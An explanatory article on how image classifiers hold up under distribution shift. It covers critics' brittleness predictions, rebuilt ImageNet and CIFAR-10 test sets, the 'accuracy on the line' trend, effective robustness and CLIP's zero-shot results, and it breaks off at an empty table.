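# Robustness to distribution shift as models and training data grow

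## The brittleness prediction and how distribution shift is measured

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers might collect a million labelled photographs, adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its answers match the labels, and then test it on photographs it was not trained on. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs. In real use, the images may differ because cameras change, a hospital buys a different scanner, or somebody uploads a drawing instead of a photo. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives is a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate under the shift.

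Critics have long argued that neural networks, the layered models behind nearly all recent AI, match patterns without understanding what the patterns are about, and so do well close to their training data and badly elsewhere. If they are right, making a network larger should not fix the problem, which is the brittleness prediction. Data can help assess this prediction, because models have grown enormously since the critics wrote and researchers have run small and large ones on the same shifted test sets.

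### The basic terms

A distribution, in this setting, is the imagined process that produces labelled examples: which objects turn up, how often, against what backgrounds and in what light. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write it as D, a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label. What one would like to know is a model's error rate over the whole of D. Nobody can measure that, so researchers take a finite test set S and compute

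error on S = (examples in S that the model labels wrongly) / (all examples in S)

and treat the result as an estimate. With 10,000 test images, chance in the sampling moves the figure by about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. Larger differences between two test sets need another explanation.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, or from whatever source researchers treat as the reference. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data that differs in source, style, place, time or form. The boundary between the two is unclear because nobody has a precise definition of a distribution such as "photographs people post online".

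Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide shifts into two kinds. A natural shift involves only unmodified data, such as photographs taken by different people in different places. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing test images, such as by adding noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control precisely, but success on them may not carry over to natural shifts, which are the fairer test of claims about real-world robustness. Across 204 image models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that more of the benefit carried over. Training on artificially distorted pictures helped models with naturally blurry photographs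 and with artworks, though hardly at all with shopfronts in a country absent from the training data.

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not under the shift. The standard example is grass in pictures of cows. Most photographed cows stand in pasture, so a model can score well by detecting pasture, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that statisticians use the phrase for any correlation that is not causal. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are spuriously correlated in this sense because the moon drives both, yet the link is stable enough to predict tides fairly well. Machine-learning researchers tend to judge a cue by whether it generalizes, whether it is relevant to the task, whether a person would use it, or whether using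 it does harm. The definition above relies on generalization, so whether a cue counts as spurious depends on which shift one has in mind.

### What the critics predicted

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) distinguishes recognizing patterns, which means finding features that go with a label or a reward, from building models of what causes what, which can then be used for purposes the system never practised. Its main example was a network that DeepMind had trained on Atari video games. On *Frostbite*, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, the network trained for the equivalent of 924 hours and still reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional who had practised for about two. The paper added that changing the colour of the objects, or the goal of the game, "would have devastating consequences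 on performance if the network is not retrained". Lake and colleagues expected later networks to look very different, and allowed that these might learn some of the missing structure from experience with related tasks.

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), distinguishes interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond the region they cover. His clearest evidence was an experiment he ran in 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied even numbers they had never seen but failed on odd ones, answering 14, for example, when the input was 15. They failed because an odd number ends in 1 in binary, and every training example had ended in 0. "Adding more hidden units didn't help, and nor did adding more hidden layers,"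 Marcus writes. He argued that the networks of 2018 had the same defect on a larger scale, doing well near their training data but starting "to break down on cases further out in the periphery".

He also cited a more recent test of sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text. When the testers inserted one irrelevant sentence into the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

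The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the point in a newspaper essay in November 2018, borrowing a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash "the barrier of meaning". The essay, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), attributes the unexpected errors of AI programs to their lack of understanding. The reprint's abstract makes the most explicit forecast in this literature: "Deeper networks and larger datasets alone are not likely" to get past the barrier. A later and more guarded article, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), reports on a workshop of thirty researchers. In it, Mitchell describes an open debate over whether more data or more layers would remove the brittleness, and concedes that "understanding" is an ill-defined word.

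*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest account of a mechanism. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails on shifted data. In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them which one was intended. Similarly, a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and combined this with how common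 pneumonia was there. It did well on scans from those hospitals and much worse on scans from new ones.

On this account, brittleness arises because the training data are consistent with more than one rule, so adding similar data does not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut opportunities are "by no means disappearing when the size of a dataset is ...". They also argued that networks generalize a good deal, but often in ways nobody intended, as when one confidently labels an abstract pattern "guitar".

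These four positions differ more than the slogan "neural networks are brittle" suggests. Marcus put "thus far" into most of the headings in his list of complaints, and he granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. His argument therefore allows for success only where the training data come to surround the test data. Mitchell, and Geirhos and colleagues, make stronger claims about what growth in models and data will do on its own. None of the four positions specifies how large a performance gap should remain, or on which test.

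### The image test sets

Much of the systematic measurement concerns images, and most of that starts from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories and roughly a million labelled training photographs. Its makers told annotators to gather only photographs, not paintings or drawings. A typical test picture is a clear, close view of one thing, such as a lighthouse against the sky. Accuracy on such pictures is the usual ID figure for image models.

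ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the shifts. Recht and colleagues repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website (Flickr) and a similar period, had crowd workers follow the original instructions, and kept 10,000 new images of the same kinds of objects. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* found that five trained people scored equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 while every model dropped, so a gap there counts against the model. The size of the gap is still debatable. Models in the original study lost 11 to 14 points, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for biases in how the new set was assembled and found a drop of 3.6%.

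ImageNet-R (the R is for renditions) changes the style of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for the kinds of images ImageNet had excluded, using phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and assembled 30,000 cartoons, paintings, embroideries, origami figures, toys and tattoos from 200 of the ImageNet categories. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the ImageNet test photographs in categories and number. A lighthouse in this set is an outline, so colour and surface texture are not much help in recognising it.

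ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs selected because a model misclassified them. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs in bulk and deleted every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter, and 80 of those remained in the final set after further filtering by program and by hand. One picture shows an American alligator swimming; classifiers labelled the animal in similar pictures a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The paper puts human accuracy at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%.

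ObjectNet is designed to avoid the usual ways people photograph objects. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers crowdsourced the images and controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint. For example, an image might show a chair lying on its back on a bedroom floor, seen from above. Comparisons with ImageNet use only the 113 categories that the two datasets share.

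How researchers choose such tests affects what later progress on them means. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle. This is sensible for finding faults, but it also means that scores on each test start low by design. ImageNet-A is an extreme case. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while more accurate ones improve drastically, a bend in the curve that comes from the filtering. The near-zero scores are therefore very weak evidence of how often classifiers get everyday photographs wrong. The finding that one network's failures carried over to others is more informative.

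### Two ways to measure the loss

The robustness gap is in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, in percentage points. The error ratio is the OOD error rate divided by the ID error rate. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The accuracies below come from Recht and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from them. AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and PNASNet was among the best networks available in 2018.

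| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Robustness gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 1.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 1.52 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 1.63 |

From AlexNet to PNASNet, the gap between the error rates on the new images and on the ordinary test images shrank by almost two percentage points. But the error rate fell to 39% of its former level on the ordinary images and only to 50% on the new ones, so the ratio of new to ordinary error rose. Robustness therefore improved if measured by extra mistakes per hundred images, but worsened if measured by the factor by which a published error rate understates the real one.

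The gap is also misleading for models with low accuracy. A model that guesses at random has no gap. An older image-recognition method than AlexNet, based on Fisher vectors, lost 11.0 points, less than AlexNet did, but it got only 35.1% of the original pictures right.

### Three claims in one word

"Brittle" can stand for three different claims, and people who disagree about whether AI is still brittle are often defending different ones.

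The most modest version of the prediction is that models score lower on shifted data than on ordinary data. Refuting it would require models that score equally well on both, across several shifts that people handle easily. The claim was plainly true of the image classifiers of 2019, since every model that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the shifted data. But it would also be true if the gap were only half a point or were closing fast, so it is too weak to support a forecast.

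As a forecast, the brittleness claim has to say that the gap does not shrink as ordinary accuracy rises. A series of more accurate models with smaller and smaller gaps would count against it. The table has a little evidence of such a trend if the gap is measured in points, but it supports the critics if the gap is measured by error ratio, so anyone who makes or denies the claim has to specify the measure.

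One could also claim that the gap between ID and OOD accuracy does not shrink beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Across many models, ID and OOD accuracy rise together in a regular way, so a model can do better on shifted data just by being better at the task in general. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model gets more shifted images right, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and Taori and colleagues call the first more robust. Evidence against the claim would be models that beat the general trend on several natural shifts without having seen similar images in training.

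Lake and Marcus mostly claim that a gap exists in the systems of their day, and give reasons to expect it to last. In their remarks on scale, Mitchell and Geirhos et al. come closest to predicting that it will not shrink. The claim about the trend comes from the researchers who measure robustness. It is the hardest of the three to refute, and treating it as what the critics had predicted all along would be unfair to both sides.

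### What "larger" means

A model can grow in parameters, in training examples, or in pretraining breadth, meaning the variety of sources, styles and subjects in its pretraining data. Marcus's extra hidden units are parameters, while Mitchell's sentence covers both parameters and data. In practice, laboratories usually train bigger networks on more data, and more data usually come from more sources. All three therefore increase together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a gain in robustness.

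Hendrycks and colleagues partly separated the effects of model size and training data on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy gap of 56.0 points between photographs and renditions. The deeper ResNet-152, trained on the same data, had a gap of 51.9. Training the ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images, from a version of ImageNet with some 21,000 categories, barely changed its gap, which was 55.8. Those extra images covered many more subjects but were still meant to be photographs. Training on about a billion Instagram pictures could help, but that network was also larger than a ResNet-50, and Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many drawings and cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count the result as evidence that more data alone improves robustness.

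Taori and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably improve robustness either. Of two networks trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the general trend and the other 0.23 points below it. Some models trained on a hundred times as much data as ImageNet contains showed no added robustness. Training on more diverse data was the only approach they examined that improved robustness to more than one natural shift, and it still left most of the gap.

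## How accuracy on shifted data tracks ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues judged these networks against a general trend that Recht and colleagues had found while studying a different question. Researchers had been choosing image models by their scores on the same few test sets for almost a decade, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether this reuse had inflated the scores. They built new test sets for two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and ran old and recent models on both the original and the new pictures.

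### The rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 very small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frog, truck and ship. The pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by typing nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 pictures back to their nouns and kept the same proportions of nouns in their new set, because the mix within a class matters. The most common noun in the airplane class, for instance, is "stealth bomber". One team member picked candidates by following the original instructions, and another checked them. The team removed near-copies of the old pictures and ran no model on the new set of about 2,000 until they had finished collecting it.

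Models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. Even on ImageNet's lenient measure, which counts a model as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses, the best network of 2018 fell from 96% on the old pictures to 90% on the new ones. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest had scored 89% on the old pictures, so the drop was equal to roughly five years of progress.

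If re-use of the test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest time to tune them to the old pictures. They lost the least. In percentage points, the two sets of results lay close to these lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mostly from a difference between the old and new pictures, though they could not rule out that re-use of the old test had added equally to every model's drop.

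The difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures is hard to see. A network trained to tell them apart was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding half of the new pictures to another network's training data raised its accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in a second. When nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for models, four did better on the old pictures and five on the new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had already called the published accuracy figures "brittle and susceptible to even minute natural variations in the data distribution" in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, an earlier report on the CIFAR-10 half of the work.

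For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues traced at least part of the drop to the share of crowd workers who had ticked each picture as belonging to its class. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. On the set where an average of 73% of workers had ticked each picture, models lost 11.8 points compared with the original test. They lost 3.2 points where the average was 85%, and gained 2.1 where it was 93%. The name ImageNetV2 normally refers to the first set, because its average is closest to that of the original pictures (71%). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was biased. Correcting for the bias reduced the drop to 3.6 points, the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. The size of the drop is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it first seemed. The relationship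 between models' accuracy on the original and new tests is more reliable, since it was close to a straight line for all three sets.

### Three thousand models

Rebuilt test sets are a narrow kind of shift, and most of the models in that study were similar kinds of network. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each one's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, and plotted one against the other. The models ranged from large neural networks to methods that predate deep learning, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures most like it.

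They also changed the scale of the plot. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, so a straight line in percentage points can hold only over part of that range. The CIFAR-10 formula above, for example, gives an accuracy of zero to a model that scores 43% on the old test, and a negative accuracy to anything weaker. The probit transform removes the ends of the scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z at which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, written Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so that going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The line then has the form

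Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

The rescaling improves the fit. Mania and Sra (2020) report in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* that, for 66 of the ImageNet models from the earlier study, the line's largest error fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, where 1 is perfect.

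| Ordinary data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
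| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

This finding is called accuracy on the line. The satellite result matters most for claims about real use, since nobody designed that shift to resemble the training data. The wildlife results are much looser, and the last one is too loose to call a precise trend. Some of that looseness is measurement noise, because the wildlife score gives every species equal weight and many species appear in ten or fewer test pictures.

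Miller and colleagues then varied one factor at a time on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 18 to 101 layers, changed the settings of the training procedure, tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data, and cut the training set from 50,000 pictures to as few as 1,000. All of these changes affected accuracy, but none moved the models off the line. A half-trained large network and a fully trained small one with the same ordinary accuracy also had about the same accuracy on the shifted data. The same held for the satellite images.

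*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image models under changes that gradually increase in strength. Its larger models lost less accuracy than its smaller ones. Within DeiT3, a family of networks in several sizes, higher ordinary accuracy explained this advantage. After the analysis controlled for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was negative, at −0.358.

### The same line, two measures of the gap

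Suppose a shift has a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.3. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.98, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy on the shifted data. Three models on this line compare as follows.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 12 points | 1.3 |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points | 1.6 |
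| 99% | 98% | 1 point | 2.1 |

The gap has almost closed by the last row, while the error ratio has risen from 1.3 to 2.1. Both columns follow from the same line, so every model in the table has zero effective robustness, which is Taori and colleagues' term for accuracy under the shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

The real CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. In Recht and colleagues' summary, the weakest model, a simple method without deep learning, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the strongest fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The gap shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9, which looks like a large gain in robustness, but the error ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.8. On the probit scale, both models lost 0.45. Near the top of the accuracy range, a constant probit loss produces a steep slope in the raw percentages, here 1.69. On ImageNet, the probit loss even grew slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to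 0.36 for PNASNet.

The choice of scale also affects predictions for models better than any in the data. For a model with a perfect score on the old ImageNet test, the line fitted to raw percentages gives 90.8% on the new test, a gap of about nine points, while the probit line gives 100%. The best ImageNet model in that study scored 83%, so the results could not settle which prediction is right. The CIFAR-10 models score as high as 98.4%, and their gap does keep shrinking as accuracy rises.

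### Why there might be a line

Older theory gives little reason to expect a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. It bounds the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions by some measure of the distance between those distributions. If the distance is large, almost any pair of accuracies is possible, and if it is small, the two must be nearly equal. Measured OOD accuracy fits neither case, because it is clearly lower than ID accuracy yet almost fully predictable from it.

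Recht and colleagues offered a simple picture, which they did not claim was the true explanation. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and that the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's overall accuracy works out as

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for any such test set, so the accuracies on two such test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much in difficulty as the old ones, the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, as in the worked example. This explanation relies on the assumption that the same images are hard for every model, which is itself a large part of what needs explaining.

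Miller and colleagues derived a line without a difficulty score. In their model there are two classes, and examples of each form a round cloud around a centre, at +μ for one class and −μ for the other, in a space of d dimensions. The classifier splits the space with a flat boundary and has a direction θ at right angles to it. Its accuracy on the probit scale is the length of μ along that direction, divided by the width σ of the clouds. The shift multiplies the centre by α, multiplies the width by γ, and pushes the centre by a fixed amount in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly affects the classifier. What remains is

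Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The result applies to every flat-boundary classifier whose training data carried no information about the direction of the push. In simulations it also held for some classifiers with curved boundaries. The derivation gives a slope but no intercept, so a model at 50% stays at 50%, whereas the measured lines generally need an intercept as well. It also covers only two classes and idealised data.

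Mania and Sra started instead from how similar the models are. For pairs of models, they counted the images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made their errors independently, these would be 12% of all images. Among the 66 ImageNet models, the figure was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. So, to a first approximation, a stronger model gets right every image that a weaker one does, plus an additional batch. If the shift makes each such batch rarer or more common by about the same factor, each point of ordinary accuracy brings a similar amount of shifted accuracy, and the models fall near a line.

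Both conditions are necessary to the argument. Mania and Sra construct three perfectly nested models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% that score 50, 90 and 90% after a large enough shift. They also construct three models with independent errors and the same ordinary accuracies that score about 65, 57 and 83% after a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. When both conditions hold to the degree seen on ImageNet, three such models must lie within about four points of a common line. The real models lie closer than that, so the argument explains why there is a trend but not fully why it is so precise. The argument also gives no particular reason to use the probit scale, and two straight line segments in raw percentages fit the ImageNet results almost as well.

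Mania and Sra also leave open whether models resemble each other so much because of shared training data, the kinds of model or something else. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which two neural networks give the same answer also follows a line from ordinary to shifted data, often with nearly the same slope and intercept as accuracy. This is useful because one can measure agreement without knowing the correct labels. The match seems to be specific to neural networks, but nearest-neighbour rules and other old methods also fall on the accuracy line, so the cause of that line is probably not peculiar to neural networks.

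### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in medicine. In Camelyon17, a model classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD patches from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%.

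Random variation between training runs does not explain the weak correlation. Averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39, against 0.40 without averaging, and starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet did not raise it either. Randomly varying the colours of the training patches, in a way that imitates the differences between hospitals, raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 with averaging. All of these models had high ordinary accuracy, so it is not known whether the trend would extend to weaker ones. The result fits the account of shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues. Several rules work at the three training hospitals, some of them probably depend on colour, and the ordinary test cannot show which one a model has learned.

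Part of the scatter on Camelyon17 may also reflect how few independent examples the test set contains. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so many of them are closely related. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making test sets of 10,000 altered copies from a limited number of original images per class. The linear trend mostly disappeared with very few originals and returned with hundreds. Even if this explains part of the scatter, it would not help a hospital choose among the models.

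Some synthetic shifts also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. Their cloud model suggests this is because independent noise disrupts the correlations between neighbouring pixels in photographs, which the derivation requires the shift to preserve. When they used noise with the same correlations as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This is the best evidence for their theory, because they used the theory to devise the experiment. The theory still does not explain why artificial fog gives a clean line when independent noise does not.

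A poorly split ordinary test can also hide the relation. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an early version of the wildlife camera dataset split them at random, so pictures of the same animal, taken seconds apart, ended up in both the training data and the ordinary test. Pretrained models got similarly high scores on that test, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. Much of the relation appeared after the dataset's makers split the pictures by date instead.

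Most of these results concern average scores. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) instead measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, using data from several sources and a shift that changes how strongly the source predicts the label. Over five training runs, the size of that change predicted worst-group accuracy on shifted data, but worst-group accuracy on ordinary data did not. Averages can also hide subsets of the data on which the trend reverses.

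### The forecast against the line

The brittleness prediction was that the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data would not shrink as ordinary accuracy rose. In percentage points, the CIFAR-10 gap fell by three quarters between the weakest and the strongest model in the summary, which refutes the prediction. The ImageNet gap barely shrank, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction. If the gap is measured as a ratio of error rates instead, the prediction holds on both test sets.

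In the worked example, the model with 99% ordinary accuracy is still the better choice for anyone affected by the mistakes, because it makes about 2 errors per hundred shifted pictures, compared with 16 for the 90% model. But neither measure shows that the stronger model has learned anything specific about handling shifts. Its position on the line is what we would expect if it had only become better at the task.

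The evidence supports the critics only in part. Adding hidden units to Marcus's small networks did not improve their performance on odd numbers, but larger image networks and more training images from the same source consistently raised accuracy on natural shifts. That growth did not produce effective robustness, however, and on Camelyon17 high ordinary accuracy did not guarantee high shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt test set, every model trained in the standard way on the original data alone will land within one point of the line. The restriction to the original data matters because some models pretrained on other data landed above the line.

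## Image-text models and robustness beyond the trend

Taori and colleagues gave a formula for how far above the line a model lies. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the ordinary test and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. Fit a line to models trained in the standard way on ImageNet, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is then

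ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Their line is straight on the logit scale, which maps an accuracy x to ln(x / (1 − x)). The logit stretches the ends of the range much as the probit does. They convert the prediction back to an accuracy before subtracting, so ρ is in percentage points.

In their hypothetical example, one model scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 70% on shifted data for the first model and 82% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6.

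Relative robustness covers what ρ leaves out. If f′ is the model that results from applying some robustness method to f, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If a change in training turned the first model into the second, τ would be +1 point even though ρ fell by 11. The opposite case matters more in practice. A method can put a model above the line by lowering its ordinary accuracy a lot and its shifted accuracy a little, so ρ rises even though the model is less accurate on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore count a method as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

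### What raised robustness in 2020

The study covered 204 models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet set. The robustness methods included distorting the training pictures, changing the network's design, and adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool it.

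Four of the natural shifts were new collections of pictures: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of still frames from videos. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, hardly any robustness method raised a model above the trend line on these shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on more data, and their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had the largest gain, 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. Of the two networks trained on Google's 300 million images, one lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, and the other showed no gain.

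Two further tests used the videos differently, scoring a model on its worst answer across about twenty neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to a person. Adversarially trained networks gave steadier answers than their accuracy predicted, averaging 6.7 points above the line on the first test and 4.9 on the second. But their relative robustness was negative, averaging −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50s, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still a much better choice on the first test.

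Some methods did improve robustness on ImageNet-R, the set of cartoons, toys and embroideries. One model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the trend line there. Combining two ways of distorting the training pictures gave 11.2 points without extra data, and one adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. The methods of 2020 therefore helped with changes of style, as Hendrycks and colleagues had also found, but did very little for new photographs of the same things.

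Taori and colleagues also tried to find out why more data helped. They trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet, and on 500, 250 and 125 of its 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell with each cut, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. The experiment did not test training sets larger than ImageNet. The researchers concluded that robustness on real data would "likely require new algorithmic ideas".

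### How CLIP learns and classifies

The largest departure from the trend line came a few months later, in January 2021, when OpenAI announced CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training). The model learned from some 400 million images and the text found with them on the internet, with no fixed list of categories.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, and the similarity of the two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. During training, CLIP receives 32,768 pictures along with the 32,768 texts that belong to them, and has to work out which goes with which. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and text j, the probability that the model gives to text j as the partner of picture i is

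p(j | i) = exp(k × s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(k × s(i, m))

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and k is a learned number that controls how sharply the model distinguishes between them. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the true partner, and does the same in the other direction, from texts to pictures. OpenAI had first tried to have a network produce the text from the picture, and found the matching task 4 to 10 times more efficient for the purpose.

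To classify pictures with CLIP, somebody writes the name of each category into a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog". The text network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and CLIP picks the category whose list is most similar to the picture's. For ImageNet, this takes a thousand sentences and none of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs. This is called zero-shot use because the model has had no training on the task's own examples, although its training data probably included a great many pictures of dogs, with all sorts of text attached.

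### Equal on ImageNet, unequal elsewhere

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on it. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also scores 76.2%, so comparing the two models' robustness requires no correction for ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
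| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

Standard networks such as ResNet-101 lie close to the line, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness on each test. On ImageNetV2, it is more than twice the best figure Taori and colleagues reported for any of their collections of new photographs and video frames. On ImageNet-R, it is well above their 29.1.

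Because the two models make the same number of errors on ImageNet, the robustness gap and the error ratio must agree on which one is more robust. The comparison is fair on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch because both use all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Shift | Gap, ResNet-101 | Gap, CLIP | Error ratio, ResNet-101 | Error ratio, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
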